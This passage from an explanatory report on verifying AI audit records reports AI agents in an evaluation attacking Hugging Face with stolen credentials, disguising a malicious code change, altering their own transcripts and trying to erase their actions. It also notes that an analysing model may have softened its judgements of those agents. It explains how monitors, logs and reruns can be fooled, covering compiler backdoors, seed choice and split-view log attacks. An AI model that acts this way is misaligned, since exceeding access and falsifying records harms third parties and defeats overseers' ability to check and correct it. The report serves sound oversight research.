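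Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. In the first 285 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found the writers of only three of them, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found the writers of six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it put the true share at roughly 30%. After two visits and several drafts, the investigators had therefore seen less than a third of the attack. OpenAI invited them back to read the larger set.

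The results were much better with the larger set. The investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and believe they found the agent behind six more. The breakdown in their appendix adds up to 101, so it probably counts one message twice. They conclude that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity in that period, but that the transcripts include only slightly over 90% of it. Some transcripts end too early, and others lost stretches when an agent's container, the closed environment in which it worked, was reset to an earlier state. A separate estimate that resets caused a loss of 3–4% is consistent with that gap.

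At the usual 95% confidence level, 99 successes in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 95%, and 93 successes with a rate as low as about 86%.

The package server happened to keep a second record of the messages, since it stored each one whether or not the agent's transcript showed it being sent. But OpenAI ran both systems and supplied both sets of data. If it had removed an agent's data from both, no unmatched message would have remained. The test also can't detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. The earlier search for signs of intrusion might have caught such an agent, but it had missed most of the attack.

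The investigators also traced messages only from the board to the transcripts, so their sample could not include a message that an agent had deleted from the board. To look for deletions, they searched the transcripts for agents trying to remove or edit messages, and found some attempts but no successful ones.

Wijk and colleagues also had to reconstruct when events happened. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not recover the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a dated reply from a website, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the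 estimates were within five minutes.

Known times tend to cluster, however, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, which agreed with the reconstruction to within a few minutes. The method is good enough to establish the main order of events, but sometimes not which of two agents acted first. The fact that OpenAI could supply those times suggests that it has more detailed records than the transcripts it shared.

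### A participant in the attack as the auditor's assistant

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents traced the sampled messages, searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and at least 122 of the transcripts recorded its own runs.

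The refund auditor had to trust the program that recomputed her hashes. In this investigation, the audited company supplied the program, and its interpretations of long, often cryptic records are much harder to check than arithmetic.

Some of the mistakes were simple. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice such errors and expect that others remain.

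Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked another Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the original summary might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

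Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They say their method was not robust to deception by the analysis agents. They also worry that reading about agents helping one another could make Sol more inclined to protect the agents under investigation.

The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, but Sol had picked out most of the transcript passages. Reading those passages could show where Sol had misjudged them, but not what it had missed elsewhere. Sol's early search for deception missed the altered transcripts. A later search aimed at tampering found 96 of them but still missed several cases that the investigators knew about.

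How much this matters depends on the finding. A person can check an action that Sol identified as the source of a message by opening the transcript at that point, so the tracing results are among the easier ones to verify. Negative findings are much harder to verify because someone would have to read all the transcripts again. For example, Sol found no agent that tried to warn a human about the attack.

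The investigators could adapt Zhao's proposed trial by planting acts of tampering in copies of some transcripts and measuring how many Sol misses. This would not rule out deception, because a model that recognised the planted cases could report those and hide real ones. Having another developer's model analyse a sample would help more, if that model did not share Sol's biases and OpenAI allowed it to read the unredacted transcripts.

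The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. They also say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. For an incident of this size, the alternative to relying on a model was a much narrower analysis.

### What the investigators cannot rule out

The limitations that Wijk and colleagues list can serve as a residual-trust statement. The investigators are frank about what the agents could have falsified without being noticed, but say much less about what OpenAI could have falsified. The last column of the table adds OpenAI wherever its position would have allowed falsification. These additions are judgements about access, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that OpenAI falsified anything.

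| What the findings assume | What supports it | Who could have made it false unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not redact the transcripts | OpenAI's assurance, and no visible sign of redaction | OpenAI |
| Agents altered transcripts only in small ways | Every alteration found was a small, obvious test | Agents skilled enough to leave no trace |
| No agent erased its past actions from a transcript | Many failed attempts and no known success | Agents, especially after July 13 |
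| The copy of the message board is intact | No successful deletion found, and little reason for one | Agents with administrator access, or OpenAI |
| Agents communicated little through other channels | OpenAI's estimates and searches of the transcripts | Agents using unknown channels, or OpenAI |
| Sol's analysis is broadly right | Spot checks by the investigators | Sol |
| Redactions to the published report hid nothing important | The investigators' own declaration | OpenAI and the investigators together |

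Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted. They use the word in its everyday sense. OpenAI gave its assurance, and no hardware signed a statement about the data.

In the altered transcripts, the investigators found small tests of tampering but no more ambitious attempts. They argue that if agents had managed to tamper without leaving a trace, some intermediate attempts should have turned up. This makes serious hidden tampering less likely, but the argument depends on Sol having been able to spot the intermediate attempts.

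The copy of the message board looks somewhat weaker as evidence given OpenAI's account. The investigators note that agents had administrator permissions on the system running the package server by July 19, the day before OpenAI made the copy. OpenAI's technical report dates the theft of an administrator signing key for that server to July 13. Agents may therefore have been able to edit the board for about a week. The investigators had no transcripts from most of that week, so they could not check whether anyone did.

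The last row of the table covers OpenAI's right to remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. As a safeguard, Wijk and colleagues declared on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the investigators mention the cut, they could have changed this declaration. Readers can't inspect the missing text, but three named people risk their reputations if the declaration is false.

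METR had accepted such terms before. Its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) examined how OpenAI had tested an open model for dangerous capabilities. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit the review's text to OpenAI for review and approval.

### The critics' case and OpenAI's own report

Critics argue that OpenAI got credit for an outside investigation that was not independent. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, supplied the data and the model that analysed it, could cut the text, and can decline to invite the same people next time. Critics also complain that no system outside the agents' reach signed, chained and time-stamped each tool call, so nobody can now prove that the transcripts are complete or that every command they show ran.

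OpenAI's own chronology supports the complaint about scope. OpenAI dates the first message on an earlier version of the board to May 12 and the most serious compromise of its infrastructure to July 19, both outside the agreed period. It also discloses that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. That date falls within the period, but the agreement excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident. The admission is credible because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake, but readers can't tell from it whether there were other mistakes.

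OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed by models to manipulate their tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Some critics go too far in saying that the altered transcripts prove this false. The transcripts would do so if OpenAI had observed those alterations and its graders or monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators. Wijk and colleagues guess that a grader would have used transcripts like theirs, but OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no grader that read transcripts, and the monitors may have used another log. The two reports are in tension, and OpenAI could resolve much of that tension by saying which logs its monitors read.

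Signed records, with outside checkpoints of the transcripts and the message board, would have let the investigators detect later changes. They would not have caught entries that were false from the start, like aider's, and finding a whole missing transcript would have required an outside list of every run. OpenAI's plan of action includes stronger isolation, more sensors on its machines and wider monitoring of chains of thought, but not signed or hash-chained records.

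Hugging Face's logs provide a check that doesn't start with OpenAI's data. When OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials on July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its response to the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account that OpenAI identified. This is good evidence that both companies were investigating the same attack.

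Hugging Face's records offer another way to check whether the transcripts are complete. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. An action in the company's logs that matched nothing in the transcripts would suggest that a transcript was missing or altered, even if the agent had never used the message board. The logs can't be fully trusted either, because the agents had gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems.

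OpenAI (2026) says it also worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of what the models did. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so its involvement does less to reassure critics who distrust OpenAI.

On the question of their independence, Wijk and colleagues disclose that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. They consider it very valuable to bring in independent researchers early, as OpenAI did while its own investigation was still under way. They also credit OpenAI's staff with answering questions openly and providing more data when asked.

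The published findings give this defence some weight. The investigators reported the altered transcripts on the same day that OpenAI played down the effect of such attempts. They also concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer, whereas OpenAI describes them as trying to steal solutions. If the investigators had refused the terms, the public might have had only OpenAI's version.

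The three visits also show how much the investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. On August 3, the investigators proposed a broader collection of data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying that the full collection would take too long. On August 12, it invited them back to collect more data after its own version of the tracing test showed how much was missing. Without that invitation, they would have had to publish an account based on about 30% of the attack, because they had no power to demand the rest.

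## Thompson's compiler, and checking AI outputs by running them again

Wijk and colleagues had to rely on a model whose analysis they could not fully check. Reading the source code of an ordinary checking program, the text its programmers wrote, is not a full check either, because the computer runs an executable that a compiler, itself a program, produces from the source. The refund auditor could read every line of her log checker's source, compile it herself and still run a program that does something other than what the source specifies.

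### A backdoor that the source does not show

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described how he altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. The password did not appear in the login program's source, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the change.

Compilers are often written in the language they compile, so an older version compiles each new one. Thompson used this to hide the alteration. He made the compiler also detect when it was compiling its own source code and add both changes to the new compiler. Once he had one such executable, he could delete the changes from the source, and anyone who compiled the clean source with that executable would still get a compromised compiler.

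Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force study of an earlier operating system. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson also tried it on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. He had altered the disassembler too, which people would have used to inspect the executable.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have put the backdoor in a lower-level program or in processor microcode, where it would be harder to find. A compromised compiler could make the auditor's checker accept a forged log, and she would not find the cause by reading the source code of either program.

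Reproducible builds solve part of the problem. A build is reproducible if the same source and tools always produce an identical executable, so anyone can compile the published source and compare the result's hash with that of the publisher's executable. This exposes a publisher who added code that isn't in the source, but not a compromised compiler that everyone uses, because all the rebuilt copies would contain the same backdoor and their hashes would match.

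### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler showed how to detect a compiler like Thompson's with a method he calls diverse double-compiling, which Henry Spencer had outlined online in 1998. It requires the suspect compiler, *A*, its published source, *s*, and a second, unrelated compiler, *T*.

1. Compile *s* with *A* and check that the result is identical to *A*. This confirms that *A* can reproduce itself. A compromised compiler passes too.
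2. Compile *s* with *T*, and call the result *B*. Because *T* translates code in its own way, *B* and *A* contain different bytes. But if *s* really is the source of *A*, they do the same job.
3. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*, and call the result *C*.
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

If *A* is a faithful translation of *s*, *A* and *B* are two translations of the same program, so they should turn the same input into the same output. The first step confirmed that *A* turns *s* into *A*, so *B* should also turn *s* into *A*. If *A* has a backdoor that is missing from *s*, *C* won't contain it, because steps 2 and 3 don't use *A*, and the comparison will fail. The second round of compiling is necessary because comparing *A* with *B* would require deciding whether two different executables behave alike, which no general procedure can do.

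The method requires a deterministic compiler, one that always gives the same output for the same source and settings. Timestamps and uninitialised memory can make the output vary. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), applies the method to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, with another company's compiler as *T*. At first the results did not match. After a long search, Wheeler found that GCC's build procedure skipped recompiling one library, so the executable contained code from two compilers. Once he corrected the procedure, every bit matched. A mismatch therefore shows that some assumption has failed, but not which one or whether anyone acted maliciously.

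The other main assumption is that *T* does not share the flaw. *T* can be slow and can even have backdoors of its own, provided they don't affect this compilation in the same way. Wheeler suggests choosing a compiler with a different history, ideally one older than *A*, and running it on a different kind of machine. This gives the checker an unusual advantage, because an attacker has to corrupt every compiler she might choose, possibly before she has chosen. Each further test with another compiler makes a shared backdoor less likely. Wheeler compares the result to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one.

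The checker still has to trust the machine that runs the test and the program that compares the files. She also has to read *s*, because a match shows only that the executable contains nothing that is missing from the source, and the source could contain a well-disguised flaw. The dissertation extends the method to operating systems by treating them as part of the compiler. Extending it to chips is possible in theory, but would require a way to tell whether two chips are equal, and chip designers are often not allowed to see exactly what the factory puts on their chips.

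### Why outsiders cannot rebuild a frontier model

To test a model this way, an auditor would treat the training data and code as the source, and the weights (the numbers the model learns) as the executable. The auditor would then train the model again and compare the hashes of the two sets of weights. Outsiders don't have the data or code for a closed frontier model, and few organisations could afford the computing power for a second training run.

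Full access would not be enough either. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) report in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that training does not produce identical weights from identical inputs. Tiny rounding differences change one update to the weights, which changes every update after it. A hash can therefore show that an operator has the same file an evaluator tested, but not that the file came from the training procedure its developer describes.

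Even an exact rebuild would prove less about a model than about a compiler. Wheeler's method is useful because people can read the source once they know it matches the compiled program. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can work out a trained model's behaviour just by inspecting its weights. Reading the training data would hardly help, since there could be a few harmful examples among billions of harmless ones.

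### Rerunning a logged prompt

Checking a single output is more practical. An auditor can take the prompt from the log, run the declared model on it and see whether she gets the logged reply. This could expose the shop that replaced its tested model with a cheaper one while the harness kept logging the old model's name.

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary. Many systems then add random noise to the scores and pick the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that fixes the entire random sequence. The same weights, prompt, settings and seed should produce the same reply.

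In practice, running a model again often doesn't produce the same output, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine first adds 0.4 + 0.4 and then 100, it gets 101. In a model, the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the server is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and gave 80 different replies. Special software can remove these differences if the chip and everything else stay the same, but providers often use a mixture of chips.

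One changed token can change the rest of a reply, so comparing two complete replies would be of little use. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called Token-DiFR. The verifier feeds the logged prompt and reply through the model together and checks, at each position, which token the model would have chosen given the logged text before it. This takes only one pass through the model, which is faster than generating the reply again.

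The method then measures how far the logged token was from winning. If *ℓ* is the model's score for a token, *g* its random noise and *T* the temperature, a setting that scales the noise, the gap between the verifier's choice *v* and the logged token *c* is

(*ℓ<sub>v</sub>* + *T g<sub>v</sub>*) − (*ℓ<sub>c</sub>* + *T g<sub>c</sub>*).

The gap is zero when the two tokens match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the verifier gets a total of 14.20 for "approved", 14.18 for "granted" and 9.00 for "denied". If the log contains "granted", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could explain, but if it contains "denied", the gap is 5.20, which would be hard to explain by rounding.

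To set the tolerance, Karvonen and colleagues ran the declared model honestly on different chips and setups and measured how large the average gap became. They capped very large gaps so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate the average. They then deliberately gave the model the wrong seed, raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, stored the weights in 4 bits per number instead of 16 (a common way to save money), or stored the model's working memory of the text in 8 bits.

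The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The score measures how well the method separates altered from honest batches while flagging fewer than 1% of the honest ones. Perfect separation scores 1.00 and guessing about 0.50.

| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
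| Working memory in 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Karvonen and colleagues report a score above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. That figure counts performance at every false-alarm rate, including rates that no auditor would accept, so the 0.98 in the table is the better guide. The temperature change escaped detection because the tolerance had to allow for legitimate differences between two types of chip. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

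A single refund decision may be only a few hundred tokens long. Rerunning it could reveal a clearly different model, but a subtle change would show up only across many decisions. An invented passage should be much easier to catch than a subtle change. Text that the same model wrote with a different seed can be detected after 100 tokens, and a paragraph the model never wrote would probably be at least as easy to detect.

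This is an advantage over methods that check the model's internal values. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a compressed fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. Large values suffer less from rounding. The verifier recomputes these values and applies fixed tolerances, such as allowing up to 38 of them to differ in order of magnitude. Ong and colleagues report no errors in their tests of changed models, prompts and numerical precision, but Karvonen and colleagues say the fixed tolerances fail to detect small changes such as quantisation (storing numbers in fewer bits).

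This kind of fingerprint also does not show who wrote the text. A provider could make up a reply, run the genuine model over it to compute the fingerprints, and pass the check. The false closing paragraph that Dai and colleagues had aider add to its records would also pass if whoever falsified the log could run the model and supply the fingerprints.

Token-DiFR is safe from this only if the provider can't choose the seed after seeing the replies. Otherwise the provider could generate a thousand replies with different seeds and log the one it preferred. The customer or an outside party should therefore set the seed before the run.

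### What a match and a mismatch mean

Auditors don't need to rerun every output. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model with the help of machines that its developers did not control, and using TOPLOC to check those machines' work. The machines' owners were rewarded for valid work and penalized for invalid work. Because they couldn't tell which outputs would be checked, checking a random sample gave them a reason to be honest every time.

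Suppose the provider uses the wrong model for a share *ε* of replies, and the auditor reruns *n* replies picked at random. If each check reliably detects a substitution, all *n* pass with probability (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If they do all pass and she accepts a risk *α* of being fooled, she can conclude that *ε* is at most 1 − *α*<sup>1/*n*</sup>. With a 5% risk and 100 clean checks, that is about 3%. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, derives a bound of this form for replaying agents' model calls. But Zhou also found that reproducibility differed by a factor of 5.8 across nine models from seven providers, so an auditor can't reuse a tolerance set for another model.

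A mismatch needs investigation before anyone alleges fraud. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that served the open model Llama 3.1 8B, with random sampling turned off so that the tests needed no seed. Two gave results close to what they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but two of them used an older template to format the conversation, which probably explained much of the difference. A dishonest provider that expects tests to run with sampling off could also serve the right model then and a cheaper one the rest of the time.

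The auditor also takes the prompt from the log. For an agent, the prompt includes the results its tools returned earlier, which she can't collect again. In the study by Dai and colleagues, the modified harness reported failed tests to the model as passes. A rerun would miss those failures because it would reuse the false results.

### Proving the computation without showing the model

Rerunning requires the weights, so outsiders can't do it for closed models unless the developer gives them access. A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check an output without learning the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then sends a reply with a proof that those weights, applied to this input, give this output. Attested hardware is another option for those willing to trust the chip's maker.

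The proofs have been far too slow for normal use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needs 2,646 seconds, or about 44 minutes, to prove a single token from Llama 2 7B, a small model by today's standards. For a slightly larger model, a 2024 system called zkLLM takes 986 seconds for the commitment and 803 seconds for the proof. Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time needed to check a proof, which seems less likely because designers of such systems try to make checking much faster than proving.

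Both papers multiply zkLLM's times by 2,000 tokens and get 23 days plus 18 days for one long reply. This is probably an overestimate. A provider should need to commit to its weights only once, and it might prove a single pass over the finished text instead of 2,000 separate steps, although that proof would be larger. Newer systems may also be faster. Even so, a shop could not wait minutes for proof of every token in a refund decision, and would at best prove a small sample afterwards.

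A valid proof also leaves three things for the auditor to establish. The first is whether the input was real, since the provider can prove a correct computation on a prompt that no customer sent. The second is whether the evaluators tested the same model. The commitment identifies a set of weights that the auditor has never seen, and it is no evidence of their safety unless the evaluators tested weights with the same commitment. The third is whether customers receive answers from the model that the proof covers. According to Ong and colleagues, most proof systems require converting the model into a restricted form of arithmetic, which lowers its quality, so the proof may cover the converted model while customers receive answers from the ordinary one.

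She also has to trust the proof system, because an error in its mathematics or code could let a provider produce a valid-looking proof of a false statement. Her verification program was itself compiled, so Thompson's problem applies to it, though a small program with public source is well suited to the kind of checking Wheeler proposed.

### When the model no longer exists

Reruns stop working when the provider withdraws the model. Outside investigators could not rerun most of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had encrypted the research model before they could begin. Providers also retire commercial models on a schedule. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) lists 22 retirements by three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months, and 17 of the models lasted less than two years. The sample is small, and the release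 dates may not match the first day of service everywhere, but disputes over a refund, a loan or a safety test can easily outlast such a model.

Ku and Siddiqui note that a provider may still have a model's weights after retiring it from a service. A model can also remain available on one cloud service after another drops it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years, but Ku and Siddiqui find nothing in its record-keeping rules that requires them to keep the model itself available.

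Rerunning a case on the provider's recommended replacement model is a poor way to check the original model's decision. Ku and Siddiqui compared Llama 3.3 70B's decisions to approve or decline 50 test cases with those of GPT-OSS 120B, the replacement recommended by the hosting company Groq. The new model reversed 19 of the 50 decisions (38%), 18 of them from approval to refusal. Ordinary variation between runs can't account for this, since repeating a case changed a model's decision in only about 2% of model-and-case pairs. However, the comparison was made after the fact from existing data, and the two models had run with different limits on length and reasoning, so the 38% is not a clean measure of how much the models differ.

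Open-weight models are easier to preserve, because anyone can store the weights and the software that runs them. For closed models, an outside custodian could hold an encrypted copy, or an auditor could rerun a random sample of decisions while the model is still in service and sign the results. A later reader would have to trust the custodian or the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof made at the time of a decision could still be checked after the model was gone, because checking it doesn't involve running the model.

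Of these records, only a usable copy of the model lets an auditor find out how it would have responded to an input it never received. For example, a customer whose refund the agent refused might want to know whether it would have approved the same request under a different name. A signed log, a verified sample and a valid proof could all confirm the refusal, but someone would have to run the model again with the different name to find out.

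## Certificate Transparency: public logs and the parties that watch them

The refund auditor could catch a rebuilt log only if somebody outside the shop had written down the number 198. Certificate Transparency applies the same precaution publicly to the certificates that identify websites. Several organisations keep logs of these certificates, and anyone can copy the logs, check that nobody has rewritten them, and search them for certificates that should not have been issued.

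### Why browsers want certificates in a log

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the server presents a certificate that ties the bank's domain name to a public key. The browser accepts the certificate if the certification authority that signed it is in the browser's root store, a built-in list of authorities to trust. But an authority on the list can vouch for sites that have never dealt with it. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), one rogue authority is enough to put everyone at risk.

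Banks once had no reliable way to learn that a certificate authority had issued a certificate in their name. In 2011, an intruder used the keys of the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue hundreds of certificates, which helped persuade engineers to make every certificate public. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes how to do this.

Before a certificate authority issues a certificate, it sends the contents to a log. The log returns a signed timestamp that commits it to adding the certificate within a fixed period. The authority then includes the timestamp in the certificate. Anyone may submit a certificate, but logs accept only those that lead back to an authority they recognise, to keep out spam.

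Browsers pressure certificate authorities to log the certificates they issue. According to *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, Chrome began enforcing logging in July 2018 for certificates issued after April 30 of that year. Firefox followed on desktop in February 2025. *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025) describes Firefox's requirement as essentially two signed timestamps. Chrome rejects unlogged certificates, which makes them useless for public websites, but its policy does not treat issuing one as misconduct by the authority.

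A timestamp proves that a log's operator made a promise, but not that the operator kept it, so other parties have to check the log itself. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling calculate in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a later version of the design, that even with an honest log, someone could use a false certificate for up to twice the promised period before the certificate became available for inspection.

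### Proofs from a tree of eight entries

With a hash chain like the shop's, an auditor has to recompute every link between last month's log and today's to confirm that one extends the other. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaced the chain with a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom row combines the two hashes below it. Certificate Transparency uses essentially the same tree.

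To show how this works, another toy function combines two hashes by adding the left one to twice the right one, multiplying the sum by 37 and keeping the last three digits. Doubling the right one makes the order matter. The bottom row below contains invented hashes for eight entries.

```
                       910
              /                   \
            728                   351
          /     \               /     \
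       862       241         667       428
       / \       / \         / \       / \
     116 305   627 433     251 370   564 940
```

The hash at the top, 910, is the root. The log's operator signs it together with the number of entries, and the result is a checkpoint.

Suppose a reader has the third entry and the checkpoint and wants proof that the entry is in the log. She computes the entry's hash, 627, and the log sends her three others: 433, 862 and 351. She then works upwards:

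- (627 + 2 × 433) × 37 = 55,241, which gives 241.
- (862 + 2 × 241) × 37 = 49,728, which gives 728.
- (728 + 2 × 351) × 37 = 52,910, which gives 910.

The last number matches the signed root. This is an inclusion proof, and she has checked it without seeing the other seven entries. With a real hash function, nobody could find a false entry and three hashes that lead to the same root. Before hashing, certificate logs also put a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

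Each additional hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover. A proof for a log of 1,024 entries needs 10 hashes, and 30 are enough for 2<sup>30</sup> entries, or about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes per hash, a 30-hash proof takes up 960 bytes. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach measured a proof of 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might have required 800 megabytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer checkpoint extends an older one. Suppose the reader saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries. The root was then 294, made by combining 728 (entries 1 to 4) with 667 (entries 5 and 6). The log now sends her 728, 667 and 428. She combines the first two and gets 294, the old root. She then combines 667 with 428 to get 351, and 728 with 351 to get 910, the new root. Because the same 728 and 667 lead to both roots, the first six entries have not changed. For a billion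 entries, the proof needs at most 31 hashes.

Neither proof can show that an entry is absent from the log. The log stores entries in order of arrival, so a bank that wants to know whether it contains a false certificate in the bank's name has to read every entry or rely on a monitor, a service that does so continuously.

### When a log shows two histories

A reader who sees only one version of a log cannot tell whether other readers see another. For example, a log operator helping a dishonest authority attack a bank's customers could keep two trees of eight entries, identical except for entry 7. Entry 7 is a false certificate for the bank in the first tree and a harmless certificate for someone else in the second. The operator sends the victims' browsers proofs from the first tree and the bank's monitor proofs from the second. In this attack, called a split view, every proof verifies.

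Once the operator has split the log, the two trees can never merge, because no later checkpoint can be consistent with both. The operator has to remember which tree each reader has seen and keep serving that one. A single mistake can expose the fraud, and so can two readers who compare their signed checkpoints. If the checkpoints cover the same number of entries but have different roots, they prove misconduct, and the operator can't deny having signed them.

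Laurie, Langley and Kasper relied on such comparisons when they wrote that Merkle trees avoid the need to trust logs blindly. But readers need some way to exchange checkpoints, and Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, writing later, did not define one. They call the exchange "gossip", describe it as a subject of active research, and conclude that until it exists each log has to count as a trusted third party. In audit trail terms, the log's operator is still a trust root.

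Gossip is awkward for browsers because asking a log about a certificate reveals which site the user has visited. Requiring timestamps from two logs reduces the problem because an attacker then needs both operators' help. Crosby and Wallach's design, which was not specific to browsers, assumes that everyone who adds an event immediately passes the resulting checkpoint to auditors and that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

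### Five witnesses and three signatures

Witnesses can compare checkpoints on behalf of readers. Each witness stores the last checkpoint it signed. When the log's operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof is valid. Readers then accept only checkpoints with enough countersignatures, so they no longer need to check with one another.

Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. To create a split view, a dishonest log operator needs three signatures on each of two conflicting checkpoints. An honest witness will sign only one, but the operator can choose which one that witness sees. A dishonest witness will sign both.

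| Dishonest witnesses | How the operator could get three signatures on each checkpoint | Would the honest witnesses find out by comparing notes? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible: five signatures can't make two sets of three | No split view to find |
| 1 | Show two honest witnesses one checkpoint and the other two the conflicting one | Yes |
| 2 | Show one honest witness each checkpoint | Yes |
| 3 or more | Use only dishonest witnesses for the hidden checkpoint | No |

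If readers require signatures from three of five witnesses, a single dishonest witness is enough to let the operator present a split view, showing different readers different versions of the log, as long as the operator can keep the honest witnesses from comparing what they see. This is because any two groups of three chosen from five witnesses share at least one member, and may share only one. In general, if readers require *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, two groups of signers share at least 2*k* − *n* members. A split view works only if every shared member is dishonest, so the scheme is safe as long as fewer than 2*k* − *n* witnesses are dishonest.

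Requiring four signatures instead of three raises that overlap from one to three, so the scheme withstands two dishonest witnesses. But the log then can't publish an acceptable checkpoint if two witnesses are offline, as it could with a threshold of three. Another option is to keep the lower threshold and have witnesses publish everything they sign, which would expose the split views in the second and third rows of the table to anyone who looked.

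The calculation also assumes that the witnesses are separate parties. If the same company administers three of the five, one corrupt administrator could produce the outcome in the last row of the table. A witness checks only that new entries were added to the log without changing earlier ones, so it would also countersign a tree containing a false certificate for the bank.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

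In September 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare learned that Fina, a Croatian certification authority, had issued twelve certificates for the IP address 1.1.1.1 without permission. Cloudflare runs a service at that address that translates domain names into numeric addresses for millions of devices. An attacker could have used one of the certificates to impersonate the service and direct people to false websites, but would have needed its private key, a victim whose device trusted Fina, and a way to intercept traffic between that device and Cloudflare. Microsoft's root store included Fina by default, but those of Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not.

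Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs, but nobody reported them publicly until September 1, 2025, in a post on the discussion site Hacker News. Fina had issued the first certificate more than eighteen months earlier, in February 2024. By the time of the post, it had revoked nine of the twelve, five of them within about half an hour of issuing them. The other three, the oldest from May, were still in force.

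Few companies were better placed to notice than Cloudflare, which operates certificate logs and a monitor that warns customers about certificates issued in their names. But the monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also had not switched on alerts for all its own domains, because it obtains a huge number of certificates for itself and the monitor could not filter out enough of the resulting noise. Staff then misjudged two reports sent through the company's vulnerability disclosure programme. A message to a public mailing list reached the right team on September 3.

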